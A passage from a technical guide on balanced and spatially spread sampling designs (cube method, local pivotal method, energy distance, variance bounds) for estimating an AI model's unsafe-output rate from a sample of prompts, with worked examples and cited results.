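3. Move forwards by λ₁ with probability λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂), and otherwise move backwards by λ₂.

The condition in step 1 preserves the totals. The probabilities in step 3 make the expected movement zero, so every prompt keeps its inclusion probability, by the same argument as for the local pivotal method. Each round of these steps also settles at least one prompt.

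For example, three prompts of 100, 200 and 300 words might each have a marker of 0.5, with the sample balanced on sample size and length. Changing the markers along the direction (1, −2, 1) preserves both totals, and the largest possible step is 0.25 either way. The markers become (0.75, 0, 0.75) or (0.25, 1, 0.25) with equal probability. Both sets add up to 1.5 prompts and 300 words, as the original markers did. The local pivotal update is the same kind of step, but it uses two prompts and preserves only the sample size.

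With p balancing variables, a suitable direction always exists while more than p prompts are undecided. The walk therefore ends with at most p undecided prompts, which the landing phase settles. Exact balance is often impossible at this point. With 2,410 German prompts in the pool, for instance, the sample would need 60.25 of them. One form of landing lists every way to complete the sample and uses linear programming to assign them probabilities that minimise the expected imbalance while preserving the expected markers. This works only for small numbers of undecided prompts, since ten have 1,024 possible completions and twenty have over a million. With larger numbers, the evaluator drops the least important balancing variable, resumes the flight phase, and repeats as needed.

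The cube method doesn't necessarily give the best possible balance. Hasler and colleagues explain that finding the optimum means solving a linear program over all possible samples, which is infeasible for more than about 30 units. Their algorithm repeatedly combines two designs with some highly balanced samples and re-optimises the probabilities. It improves on the cube method while keeping the inclusion probabilities exact.

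### When balancing helps, and how many variables it can handle

Balancing works best when the outcome is close to a linear function of the balancing variables. Consider a pool of eight prompts with lengths of 100, 200 and so on up to 800 words, from which an evaluator draws four. The average length is 450 words, and all three of these samples match it:

| Lengths in the sample | Estimate if the four longest prompts are unsafe | Estimate if the four middle prompts are unsafe |
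| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 200, 700, 800 | 50% | 0% |
| 300, 400, 500, 600 | 50% | 100% |
| 100, 300, 600, 800 | 50% | 50% |

The true rate is 50% in both cases. Matching the average length works well if risk rises with length, but not if risk peaks in the middle. The evaluator could also balance on squared length or on length bands, but would have to think of this before drawing the sample.

Deville and Tillé tested the method by drawing 20 of 50 clusters of Swedish municipalities, balanced on four variables. For eight variables not used for balancing, the mean squared error was between 9% and 85% lower than with a design balanced only on sample size, so the benefit of the same sample can vary widely between outcomes. They also report that balancing reduced variances by 20% to 90% compared with simple random sampling in several projects at the French statistics office.

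The landing phase limits the number of balancing variables, p. It settles the selection of at most p prompts, so in a sample of n prompts its error in an estimated average is of order p/n, while the error under simple random sampling is of order 1/√n. Balance is nearly exact when p is well below √n, which is about 22 for a sample of 500. *Revisiting Randomization with the Cube Method* (Davezies, Hollard and Vergara Merino, 2024) derives the same limit for bounded variables in randomised trials, where the method chooses the treatment group. A dozen languages and harm categories should be few enough to balance well in a sample of 500, but an embedding with hundreds of coordinates would have too many.

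Within this limit, balancing on a useless variable does little harm. Davezies and colleagues simulated trials with 500 participants and up to 30 variables, only one of which was related to the outcome. Adding the 29 irrelevant variables did not noticeably reduce the precision of the cube method, but stratification lost much more precision. Dividing just four variables into fifths creates 625 strata, more than the number of participants.

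### Balancing and spreading at once

A sample with the right totals can still bunch together. *Probability Sampling Designs* used the cube method to draw samples of 50 points, balanced on both coordinates, from a 40-by-40 grid, and the samples were not well spread.

*Doubly balanced spatial sampling with spreading and restitution of auxiliary totals* (Grafström and Tillé, 2013) solved this with the local cube method. The method picks an undecided prompt at random, forms a tight cluster of p + 1 neighbouring prompts, and runs the flight phase on that cluster alone. This is the smallest cluster size that guarantees a direction preserving all p totals. Selecting one prompt generally lowers the markers of the others in its cluster, so close neighbours rarely enter the sample together. When fewer than p + 1 undecided prompts remain, the usual landing phase decides the rest. If sample size is the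 only balancing variable, the clusters are pairs and the method is the local pivotal method.

The evaluator can balance the sample on one set of variables and spread it over another. For prompts, a natural choice is to balance on language, harm category and length, and to spread over the embedding. Grafström and Tillé justify the combination with a model in which the outcome is a linear function of the balancing variables plus errors that are similar for nearby units. The expected variance then has two parts. Balancing removes the part that comes from the linear function, and spreading reduces the part that comes from selecting units with similar errors.

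They tested the method by drawing 50 of 164 soil measurements from the Meuse floodplain, balanced on copper, elevation and organic matter and spread over the map. The variance ratio was 0.23 for zinc, 0.22 for lead and 0.16 for cadmium. The corresponding ratios were 0.30, 0.36 and 0.18 for the cube method without spreading, and 0.64, 0.59 and 0.68 for the local pivotal method, which used only map coordinates. Most of the gain came from balancing, but this comparison favours balancing because copper concentrations closely track those of the other metals.

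Spreading the sample on the right variables already gives approximate balance. In a well-spread sample, each sampled prompt represents a neighbourhood of about 40 prompts in the baseline. If the prompts in a neighbourhood have similar lengths, 40 times the sampled prompt's length is close to their total length, and the sum over all neighbourhoods is close to the pool's total. *Why well spread probability samples are balanced* (2013) extends this result to any outcome close to a Lipschitz function of the features, meaning a function whose change between two points is at most a constant times the distance between them. A yes-or-no outcome can switch between 0 and 1 even when two prompts are very similar, so for prompts the result applies at best to the underlying risk.

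Grafström and Tillé measured this effect by drawing 400 points from a 40-by-40 grid. Compared with simple random sampling, the local pivotal method reduced the variance of the estimated coordinate totals by 96% in one direction and 99% in the other. The local cube method reduced both by more than 99%. Explicit balancing therefore adds little with two features but matters more as the number of features grows. When Robertson and colleagues spread samples over 20 features, the error in the totals was 73% of that under simple random sampling with the local pivotal method, and 26% with the local cube method.

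### Matching the whole distribution

In the pool of eight prompts, the poor samples had the right average length but the wrong mix of lengths. Grafström and Prentius (2026), in *Distributionally balanced sampling designs*, aim to match the whole distribution of the features, so that the evaluator doesn't have to guess which totals matter. They measure the mismatch by the energy distance:

E = 2 × D(sample, pool) − D(sample, sample) − D(pool, pool)

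Each D is the average distance between two prompts drawn at random, with replacement, from the sets in brackets. The first term is small when the sampled prompts lie close to the bulk of the pool, and the second lowers the energy distance more when the sampled prompts are farther apart. The third is the same for every sample. The energy distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

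For the sample with lengths of 100, 200, 700 and 800 words, E = 2 × 312.5 − 325 − 262.5 = 37.5. The four middle lengths also give 37.5, even though they bunch in the centre instead of at the ends. The third sample in the table gives 2 × 287.5 − 300 − 262.5 = 12.5, the lowest possible value for any four of these eight prompts.

A distributionally balanced design minimises the average energy distance between the pool and the samples the design can produce. Grafström and Prentius arrange the pool of N prompts in a circle, pick a random starting point and take the next n prompts. Each prompt belongs to n of the N possible blocks, so its inclusion probability is n/N whatever the order. A computer can therefore improve the order before the draw by swapping prompts and keeping the swaps that lower the average energy distance. It also keeps some that raise it, to avoid getting stuck in a local minimum.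 This takes minutes on a desktop computer for pools of up to about 20,000 prompts, and an evaluator can divide a larger pool into strata and optimise each one separately.

On the circle, every prompt has to form a good sample with the prompts next to it. A second paper, *Distributionally balanced sampling designs via minimum tactical configurations* (Grafström and Prentius, 2026), replaces the circle with a list of samples in which every prompt appears equally often, and draws one sample from the list at random. In the baseline, the shortest such list has 40 samples of 500 prompts, with each prompt in exactly one sample. The algorithm then has to divide the pool into 40 parts that each resemble the whole pool. Prompts in different parts can never be sampled together, which makes the variance harder to estimate.

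The length of the list is N divided by the greatest common divisor of N and n, so a pool of 20,001 prompts would need 20,001 samples instead of 40. The evaluator can avoid this by first using the local pivotal method to choose 20,000 of the 20,001 prompts, which keeps the overall inclusion probability at exactly 500/20,001. The R package rsamplr, available on CRAN, implements both designs, but only for equal inclusion probabilities.

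### Exchanging prompts between candidate samples

Robertson and colleagues later extended the approach to unequal probabilities. If an evaluator deliberately draws risky prompts more often, the sample should not look like the pool as it stands. They therefore compare it with a version of the pool in which each prompt counts in proportion to its inclusion probability. Their algorithm has three stages:

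1. Put the prompts in random order and select along a line as in Stevens and Olsen's design, but from J starting points at equal intervals of 1/J, with a common random shift. This gives J candidate samples of n prompts.
2. Pair up the candidates at random. In each pair, find the exchange of one prompt for another that most reduces the sum of the two energy distances, and make it if the sum falls. An exchange may only involve prompts that the other candidate does not already contain. Repeat with new random pairs for a set number of rounds.
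3. Pick one candidate at random, each with probability 1/J.

With the eight prompts, two candidates might start as {100, 200, 700, 800} and {300, 400, 500, 600}, with an average energy distance of 37.5. Swapping 200 for 300 reduces the average to 25, and swapping 700 for 600 reduces it to 12.5. The candidates are now {100, 300, 600, 800} and {200, 400, 500, 700}. If the four middle prompts are unsafe, both candidates give the correct estimate of 50%, but the original candidates gave 0% and 100%.

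As in linear assignment sampling, the exchanges preserve the inclusion probabilities because they only move prompts between candidates. Let m_i be the number of candidates that contain prompt i. The final draw selects prompt i with probability m_i/J, and no exchange changes m_i. Before the exchanges, a randomly chosen candidate has a starting point that is uniform between 0 and 1, so it contains prompt i with probability π_i. The expected value of m_i/J is therefore π_i both before and after the exchanges.

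This holds on average over the random start. With 100 candidates and π_i = 0.025, each prompt appears in two or three of them, so its chance of being selected in a given run is 2% or 3%. An evaluator who generates several collections and keeps the one with the lowest energy distance loses the guarantee.

### Three checks on a drawn sample

Robertson and colleagues use three measures to compare samples, and an evaluator can compute all of them before judging any output:

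- Voronoi spatial balance is the index B from the previous section, which is 0 for a perfectly spread sample.
- Energy distance measures how far the sample's distribution of features is from the pool's, weighted by inclusion probability if these differ.
- The error in the totals is the length of the vector of differences between the estimated and true totals of the auxiliary variables, √Σ (X̂_j − X_j)². The variables need comparable scales here too.

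The raw values depend on the pool, the sample size and the number of features, so they mean little without a comparison. Robertson and colleagues divide each by its average under simple random sampling. For samples of 50 from 1,000 simulated points with five features, the ratios were:

| Design | Spatial balance | Energy distance | Error in the totals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local pivotal method | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
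| Local cube method | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Circular order | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| List with equal frequencies | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Pairwise exchange | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Designs differ much more in how well they match the totals than in spatial balance, so a single measure could rank them misleadingly. These checks are best used to choose a design by simulation before the real draw, not to reject a sample afterwards. They cover only the features, so a sample can pass all three even when the features are unrelated to risk.

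### Results for soil metals and maintenance records

Robertson and colleagues' Meuse test, which compared random pairing with pairing neighbours, also included the local cube method and pairwise exchange. Each design drew 20 of the 155 locations with probabilities proportional to copper concentration. In the first setting, the designs used map coordinates, elevation, organic matter, lead and zinc, and the outcome was cadmium. In the second, lead and zinc were also outcomes, so the designs used only map coordinates, elevation and organic matter. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the true total. The baseline is the random pivotal method, which pairs locations at random.

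| Design | Cadmium, first setting | Cadmium, second setting | Lead, second setting | Zinc, second setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pivotal method | 10.11% | 10.12% | 7.37% | 6.37% |
| Local pivotal method | 6.27% | 6.73% | 5.99% | 4.90% |
| Local cube method | 6.03% | 6.71% | 5.86% | 4.96% |
| Pairwise exchange | 5.41% | 5.56% | 4.96% | 4.15% |

Pairwise exchange had the lowest error in all four columns. Its variance was about 20% to 30% lower than that of the better local method. But for cadmium in the first setting, the local pivotal method achieved about 86% of the total reduction in variance. The local cube method was hardly better than the local pivotal method, and slightly worse for zinc.

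Grafström and Prentius found a similar ranking with equal probabilities on 162 Meuse locations, again drawing 20. For zinc, the error was 16.8% with simple random sampling, 10.2% with the local pivotal method and 8.4% with the equal-frequency list. All these results come from a single floodplain, where metal concentrations vary smoothly and closely track the features. A better match would probably reduce the error less for rare yes-or-no outcomes.

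*Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (Malyi, Shek and colleagues, 2026) applies the cube method to a problem closer to model evaluation. A language model labelled 16,316 wind turbine maintenance records with a system code, a maintenance type, an action and a failure mode. The researchers then used the cube method to choose 800 records for one of them to check by hand. They gave every record the same inclusion probability and balanced the sample on 15 categories of labelling outcome, such as whether the model had changed the maintenance type. They fixed the random seed in advance and did not redraw. The largest gap between a category's share of the sample and its share of the archive was 0.224 percentage points. A simple random sample would typically be off by about 1.2 points for that category.

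The gain in precision depended on how well the categories predicted the model's errors. The checker approved 87.3% of the maintenance types, with a 95% margin of 1.7 points, compared with about 2.3 for a simple random sample with the same result. The categories predicted errors well here, because the approval rate was 99% for types the model had kept and 65% for those it had changed. For system codes, approval was 94.8% and varied little between categories, so the margin was 1.5 points, the same as simple random sampling would give. System codes also had the lowest error rate of the four fields, about 5%, which makes them the closest to a test for rare unsafe outputs.

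## How much variance spreading can remove

In the wind turbine study, the same 800 records gave a variance a little over half that of simple random sampling for maintenance types, but no reduction for system codes. Writing the variance as a sum over pairs shows how such differences arise and how much any spreading design can reduce the variance when unsafe outputs are rare.

### The share of disagreeing pairs

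Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, note that the variance of standard estimators depends on the design only through the inclusion probabilities π_i and π_ij. For a design with a fixed sample size, *Probability Sampling Designs* gives a form of the variance usually named after Sen, Yates and Grundy:

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) Σ (π_i π_j − π_ij) × (y_i/π_i − y_j/π_j)², counting each pair of prompts once

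The first factor, the weight of the pair, is zero if the design selects the two prompts together as often as independent draws would, and it reaches its maximum, π_i π_j, if the design never selects them together. The second factor is zero if the two prompts have the same value of y/π, so a good design puts its weight on such pairs.

No design can reduce the total weight. For a given prompt i, the products π_i π_j over all other prompts add up to π_i (n − π_i), because the inclusion probabilities sum to n. The joint probabilities π_ij add up to (n − 1) π_i, because a sample that contains prompt i also contains n − 1 others. The weights of the pairs that include prompt i therefore add up to

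π_i (n − π_i) − (n − 1) π_i = π_i (1 − π_i)

This total depends only on π_i, so once the evaluator has set the inclusion probabilities, the design determines only which other prompts share each prompt's weight.

With equal inclusion probabilities and outcomes of 0 and 1, the formula becomes much simpler. Every π_i equals f, so each prompt has a total weight of f(1 − f). Summing over N prompts counts each pair twice, so the weight of all pairs together is N f (1 − f)/2, or n(1 − f)/2. A pair contributes only if one output is safe and the other unsafe, and its squared difference is then 1/f². Let D be the share of the total weight that belongs to such disagreeing pairs. Then

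Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) × (1/f²) × D × n(1 − f)/2 = (1 − f) D / (2n)

Simple random sampling gives every pair the same weight, so D is the share of pairs that disagree, which is 2θ(1 − θ) × N/(N − 1), or about 2θ(1 − θ). In the baseline, D is 0.0392, and the formula gives the usual standard error of 0.62 percentage points. For any other design with the same n, the variance ratio is its D divided by 0.0392.

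The six-prompt pool from the description of the local pivotal method provides a simple check of the formula. Simple random sampling gives D = 0.6 and a variance of (2/3) × 0.6 / 4 = 0.1, as before. The local pivotal method never selects two phishing prompts or two bread prompts together, so each prompt's entire weight falls on partners with the same outcome, and both D and the variance are zero.

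### Why the nearest neighbour is not enough

The weight of a pair is f² − π_ij, and π_ij cannot be negative, so no pair can have a weight above f². Each prompt has f(1 − f) to distribute. It therefore needs at least

f(1 − f) / f² = N/n − 1

partners, which is 39 in the baseline. Even if the design never selects a prompt together with its nearest neighbour, that neighbour accounts for only 1/39 of the prompt's weight. Spreading works well only if risk is similar across the nearest 40 or so prompts, counting the prompt itself.

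This limit assumes that no pair has a negative weight, which is true of the local pivotal method. Greene and Dasgupta state that the method's joint probabilities π_ij never exceed π_i π_j, and this follows from the update rules. The product of two markers, δ_i δ_j, starts at π_i π_j and ends at 1 if both prompts enter the sample and at 0 otherwise, so its expected final value is π_ij. The expected product stays the same when an update pairs i or j with a third prompt. When an update pairs i with j, the product falls to 0 under the first rule and by (1 − δ_i)(1 − δ_j) under the second. The expected product therefore never rises, and a pair has weight under the local pivotal method only if an update can pair its two prompts.

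The exact weights of the local pivotal method are hard to calculate, but ordered pivotal sampling gives a simple case with the same total. Chauvet showed that when N is a multiple of n, ordered pivotal sampling with equal probabilities is the same as drawing one unit at random from each of n consecutive blocks. In the baseline the blocks contain 40 prompts, and each prompt gives the maximum weight f² to the other 39 in its block and none to the rest of the pool. Suppose the list follows the embedding, so that similar prompts share a block, and the 400 unsafe outputs come in groups of equal size, with each group in its own block:

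| Unsafe outputs in each affected block of 40 | Affected blocks | Variance ratio | Standard error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 400 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second row could describe a pool with 80 successful attacks, each in five rewordings that the embedding places right next to each other. Even with this tight clustering, spreading lowers the variance by only 8%, because 35 of the 39 other prompts in an unsafe prompt's block are safe.

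A larger sample makes the blocks smaller. With 2,000 judgements instead of 500, each block contains 10 prompts, so the same groups of five each fill half a block. The variance is then 0.57 times that of a simple random sample of 2,000 prompts. Spreading can therefore become more useful as the sampling fraction grows, because similarity within smaller groups can then reduce the variance.

### A region 27 times as risky

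Unsafe prompts may also be concentrated in a broad region without forming tight groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 prompts are about a sensitive subject, and 300 of them (15%) get unsafe outputs. Of the other 18,000, 100 (0.56%) do. The sensitive region is then 27 times as risky as the rest, and the overall rate is still 2%.

Suppose also that the features identify this region perfectly but do not help to predict risk within it. The best that spreading can do is to draw exactly 50 prompts from the sensitive region and 450 from elsewhere every time, in proportion to the size of each region. The variance within the regions then remains:

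0.1 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.0056 × 0.9944 = 0.0177

Under simple random sampling, the corresponding figure is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The variance ratio is 0.90, and the standard error falls from 0.62 to 0.59 percentage points. Simple random sampling would reach the same standard error with about 550 judgements instead of 500.

The gain is small because most of the prompts in the risky region are safe. Let R be the unsafe rate of the region in which an unsafe prompt lies, averaged over all the unsafe prompts. Here 300 of them lie in a region with a rate of 15% and 100 in a region with a rate of 0.56%, so R is 11.4%. If each prompt's weight is spread evenly over its own region, an unsafe prompt disagrees with a share 1 − R of its partners. This gives D = 2θ(1 − R) and

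variance ratio = (1 − R) / (1 − θ)

In the example, an unsafe prompt's partners are safe 98% of the time under simple random sampling and 88.6% of the time under perfect spreading. The risk ratio of 27 hardly matters by itself. If all 400 unsafe outputs had come from the sensitive region, the risk ratio would be infinite, but R would be only 20% and the variance would fall by 18%.

Spreading would halve the variance only if the average unsafe prompt lay in a region where about half of the prompts are unsafe. Better features could achieve this by narrowing the risky region. If they could isolate a region of 400 prompts that contained the same 300 unsafe prompts, the rate there would be 75%, and perfect spreading would remove about 55% of the variance. Drawing more of the sample from the risky region can also reduce the variance considerably, even with the original two regions.

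The same calculation gives a very different result for a pool with a rate near 50%. Suppose half of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 90% and the other half a rate of 10%, so the first half is only nine times as risky. R is then 82%, and perfect spreading removes 64% of the variance. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from accuracy tests to safety. Spreading can remove much more of the variance on a benchmark where a model gets half of the questions right than in a pool with a 2% unsafe-output rate, even if the features separate hard questions from easy ones no better than they separate risky prompts from safe ones.

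The survey results for soil metals are even further from the rare-event case. In Grafström and Prentius's equal-probability test on the Meuse data, the local pivotal method reduced the typical error for cadmium from 23.4% to 12.0%, a variance ratio of 0.26. Neighbouring sites can have nearly equal concentrations, but outputs are coded 0 or 1, so a safe output and an unsafe one differ by 1 even when their prompts have almost the same risk.

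### Chance in the model's output

The examples so far treat each prompt's output as fixed. Now let p_i be the probability that prompt i produces an unsafe output on a single run, so that θ is the average of the p_i. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) defines this probability as the share of responses that an automatic auditor labels unsafe when the same prompt is run many times. In the paper's example, a request for a joke to make a grandfather laugh may produce harmless answers at first and eventually one that demeans a minority.

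The variance of a single outcome, for a prompt drawn at random from the pool, then has two parts:

θ(1 − θ) = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first part the data variance and the second the prediction variance. The data variance comes from differences between prompts, while the prediction variance comes from chance in generation and remains even if the evaluator reruns the same prompts.

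Spreading can reduce only the data variance. An embedding depends on the text of the prompt, so at best it predicts p_i, and it contains no information about which of two equally risky prompts will happen to produce an unsafe output on a particular run. If the evaluator judges K independent generations for each sampled prompt and averages them, the variance of the estimated rate is approximately

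Var(θ̂) ≈ [ r (1 − f) Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / K ] / n

where r is the variance ratio that the design would achieve if it could observe the probabilities p_i directly. Repeated generations reduce the second term and leave the first as it is. The second term has no factor 1 − f, because running every prompt in the pool once would still leave some generation noise.

How much each method can reduce the variance depends on how the 2% unsafe-output rate arises. The table compares three pools with this same rate, with 500 prompts sampled from each. It gives the variance as a fraction of its value under simple random sampling with one generation per prompt, ignoring the small correction 1 − f. Perfect spreading means r = 0, which removes the data variance.

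| Pool | Five generations per prompt | Perfect spreading | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 prompts are always unsafe, the rest never | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 prompts are unsafe 40% of the time, the rest never | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Every prompt is unsafe 2% of the time | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

In the middle pool, Var(p_i) is 0.0076 and the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.0120. Even if the features predicted every p_i exactly, spreading could remove at most 39% of the variance.

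Running five generations per prompt requires 2,500 outputs and 2,500 judgements. The evaluator could instead run 2,500 different prompts once each, which would reduce the variance to 0.20 or slightly less in all three pools. Under simple random sampling with a fixed number of judgements, new prompts are at least as good as repeats. Repeats make more sense when the pool is small enough to run completely, or when the evaluator also wants to know the risk of individual prompts.

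There is some evidence that generation noise matters in safety tests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran models with 7 to 12 billion parameters under five random seeds and measured how often their decision to refuse a request changed. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting intended to remove randomness, and 19.4% at temperature 1. A single run agreed with the result of several runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures are for refusals by fairly small models. An evaluator would still have to estimate the mean of p_i(1 − p_i) for unsafe outputs by running some prompts at least twice.

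For a well-aligned model, the third pool in the table may be more realistic than the first. Davidov and colleagues mention unsafe probabilities as low as one in a million for a single prompt. If the unsafe outputs in a pool come mostly from very many prompts with tiny probabilities, nearly all the variance is generation noise, and no choice of features will make spreading useful. Davidov and colleagues also warn that successive responses are not always independent, for example when a user asks a chatbot to regenerate its answer in the same conversation. The formula with K applies only if the evaluator starts each generation from scratch.

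### A bound based on energy distance

Energy distance, the measure of mismatch between a sample's features and the pool's, gives a more general limit on the error. Grafström and Prentius proved that for any equal-probability design with a fixed sample size,

Var(θ̂) ≤ ‖h‖² × (average energy distance between the sample and the pool)

The bound assumes that each outcome equals h(x_i), where x_i is the feature vector of prompt i and h belongs to a particular class of smooth functions. The norm ‖h‖ measures how abruptly h changes. The proof bounds the squared error of each possible sample by ‖h‖² times that sample's energy distance from the pool, then averages over the design. The bound is therefore low if the samples resemble the pool and the outcome changes slowly with the features.

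With a single feature, the norm is easy to calculate. For the smoothest function that passes through all the outcomes, ‖h‖² is half the sum of (change in outcome)² / (gap in the feature) over neighbouring prompts, with the prompts sorted by that feature. In the earlier example, the eight prompts have lengths of 100, 200 and so on up to 800 words, and the four middle ones are unsafe. The outcome changes by 1 twice, each time across a gap of 100 words, so ‖h‖² is 0.01. The sample with lengths of 100, 200, 700 and 800 words has an energy distance of 37.5, so its squared error is at most 37.5 × 0.01 = 0.375 and its error is at most 61 percentage points. The actual error is 50 points. The sample with lengths of 100, 300, 600 and 800 words has an energy distance of 12.5, so its error is at most 35 points, and its actual error is zero.

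The condition can fail completely when each prompt's value is a single output scored 0 or 1. Robertson and colleagues point out, in their version for unequal probabilities, that units with identical feature vectors must have identical values after division by the inclusion probability. If a pool contains the same prompt twice and chance makes one output safe and the other unsafe, no function of the features can reproduce both outcomes.

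When all the vectors differ, some function in the class passes through every outcome, but its norm may be very large. If a safe and an unsafe prompt differed in length by one word, that one change would add 0.5 to ‖h‖². An energy distance of 12.5 would then allow an error of up to 250 percentage points, which is a useless limit for a rate between 0% and 100%.

The bound is better suited to the probabilities p_i, which may vary smoothly even though the outputs do not. If p_i = h(x_i) and the generations are independent, the bound limits the part of the variance that comes from the choice of prompts, and generation noise adds the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n. Whether real risk probabilities are smooth in an embedding is an empirical question. If a small change of wording turns a refusal into an unsafe answer, h would again have a large norm.

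Spreading reduced the energy distance less as the number of features grew in simulations by Robertson and colleagues, which sampled 50 of 1,000 points. The average energy distance under the local pivotal method was 15% of its value under simple random sampling with two features, 60% with ten and 73% with twenty. For pairwise exchange, the figures were 7%, 35% and 44%. These are not variance ratios, because the bound only limits the variance from above. The actual variance can be far below the bound, so a design with a lower energy distance may still give a less precise estimate for a particular outcome.

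### The worst case

Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen (2016) proved in *A comparison of pivotal sampling and unequal probability sampling with replacement* that pivotal sampling never has a larger variance than drawing n units independently with replacement. This limits how much an evaluator who doubts the features can lose by using a spread sample.

Sampling with replacement is only slightly less precise than simple random sampling when the sampling fraction is small. Chauvet had already worked out the exact limit for ordered pivotal sampling with equal probabilities, again with N a multiple of n. For the least favourable outcome, the variance ratio is

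(N − 1) / (N − n)

This limit is 1.026 in the baseline, so the variance can rise by at most 2.6%. Ordinary systematic sampling, which takes every 40th prompt on the list from a random start, has a limit n times as high, or 513. It reaches this limit if the outcomes repeat along the list with a period of 40, because all n prompts in the sample then have the same outcome.

Chauvet also calculated the ratios for three variables in a population of 12 units. With a sample of four, ordered pivotal sampling had a variance ratio of 0.17 for a variable that followed the order of the list, 0.95 for one that was nearly unrelated to it, and 1.36 for one arranged to be unfavourable. Systematic sampling had a ratio of 5.44 for the unfavourable variable. The limit for ordered pivotal sampling in this case is 11/8, or 1.375. The possible loss is much larger than in the baseline because the sample contains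 a third of the population.

Chauvet and Ruiz-Gazen claim the result in their abstract for any implementation of pivotal sampling, but their theorem covers only designs in which the units compete in a fixed order, or in an order that the evaluator shuffles before the procedure starts. It doesn't cover the local pivotal method, in which the next opponent depends on which prompts have survived so far. The result can fail when the order depends on the survivors. For example, an evaluator might draw two prompts from eight that form four close pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe prompt. If the prompts in each pair compete first, and the survivors then compete with survivors of the opposite kind where possible, the variance is 12.5% higher than with replacement.

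The pair weights provide a limit that does apply to the local pivotal method. Every disagreeing pair contains an unsafe prompt. Each of the θN unsafe prompts has a total weight of f(1 − f), and the weight of all pairs is N f(1 − f)/2. Since no weight is negative, the disagreeing pairs can have at most a share 2θ of the total. With D no higher than 2θ, the variance is at most (1 − f)θ/n, and the variance ratio is at most about

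1 / (1 − θ)

The largest possible variance, (1 − f)θ/n, is also the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator when each prompt is included independently with probability f. This design is the equal-probability case of Poisson sampling, which Skalnes and Oberst describe as popular in recent machine learning work on choosing which examples to label. They criticise it because the sample size is random, which makes costs unpredictable and can add variance. For a rare outcome, the added variance is small. In the baseline, the variance is 2% higher than under simple random sampling.

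With a 2% unsafe-output rate, the local pivotal method can therefore raise the variance by at most 2%, however badly the embedding matches the risk. At a rate of 50%, it can at most double the variance. In the four-prompt pool where each phishing prompt ended up next to a bread prompt, the variance ratio was 1.5, which equals this limit of 2 multiplied by the small-pool factor (N − 1)/N = 3/4.

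## Choosing the coordinates in which to spread the sample

In good coordinates, the 40 or so prompts around an unsafe prompt are often unsafe too. An evaluator who already has judgements of an earlier model on the same pool can easily check this by finding each unsafe prompt's 39 nearest neighbours in the proposed space and counting how many are also unsafe. The average share estimates R in the variance ratio (1 − R)/(1 − θ). If θ is 2%, R has to reach about 12% to reduce the variance by a tenth.

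### Which text to embed, and with which model

The evaluator should embed whatever differs between prompts and could change the model's answer. If the whole pool runs under one system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), embedding the user's turn is enough. Adding a long system prompt to every question makes the vectors more alike and may push the question past the embedding model's length limit. If the pool covers several products with different system prompts, labeling each system prompt is simpler than embedding it, because there are usually only a few.

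Conversations are harder to embed than single prompts because the last user turn may only ask the model to continue, so its risk depends on the earlier turns. But a single vector for the whole conversation can obscure the one turn that matters. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with software agents, whose records of a task often run to dozens of steps. It embeds each step separately and represents each record by joining five vectors of 768 numbers into one of 3,840: the average over all steps, the standard deviation, and the first, middle and last steps. An average alone could not distinguish two records with the same steps in a different order. For a conversation, the average over all turns joined to the last user turn is probably enough.

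They also cleaned the text first, replacing random identifiers and temporary file paths with placeholders and deleting boilerplate that appeared in nearly every record. This cleaning also makes sense for prompts, unless the repeated text is itself an attack. They also removed words such as "passed" that gave away the result, because they had already grouped the tasks by past results and wanted the embedding to add different information. An evaluator who spreads a sample has no such reason to delete traces of an earlier model's results, which are useful features.

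Ayyad and colleagues embedded what agents had done on earlier runs, not the task descriptions. A safety evaluator could similarly embed an earlier or cheaper model's answer to each prompt. Refusals tend to resemble one another, so the answers may separate refused prompts from answered ones better than the prompts do. The evaluator would have to run that model on the whole pool, but nobody would have to judge the answers.

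The embedding model has to handle the pool's languages and its longest texts. Ayyad and colleagues chose Nomic Embed v1.5 because it accepts up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) and runs on consumer hardware. Among models that meet these requirements, public rankings are a weak guide, since they mostly measure how well a model finds texts on the same subject. Comparing R for two or three candidates is more informative.

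### Distance, scale and labels

For embeddings of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), so both measures give the same neighbours. Euclidean distance is more convenient when the evaluator wants to include other features, because each feature adds its squared difference to the squared distance. Robertson and colleagues recommend scaling each variable to reflect its intended influence on the design.

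Suppose the embeddings have unit length, the average cosine similarity between two prompts in the pool is 0.6, and the evaluator adds a risk score with a standard deviation of 1 as an extra coordinate. The average squared distance between two prompts is then 0.8 from the embedding plus 2 from the score, so the score contributes 71% of the total. If the evaluator instead standardises each of the 768 embedding coordinates to a standard deviation of 1, the embedding contributes 1,536 and the score still contributes 2, or about 0.1% of the total, so the score has almost no effect on which prompts are neighbours.

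Robertson and colleagues standardised every variable for the Meuse soil data, which makes sense for elevation and organic matter because they have different units. Embedding coordinates share a unit, and standardising them individually magnifies directions in which the prompts hardly differ, which may be mostly noise. It is usually better to scale the embedding as a block, leaving the coordinates' relative scales unchanged.

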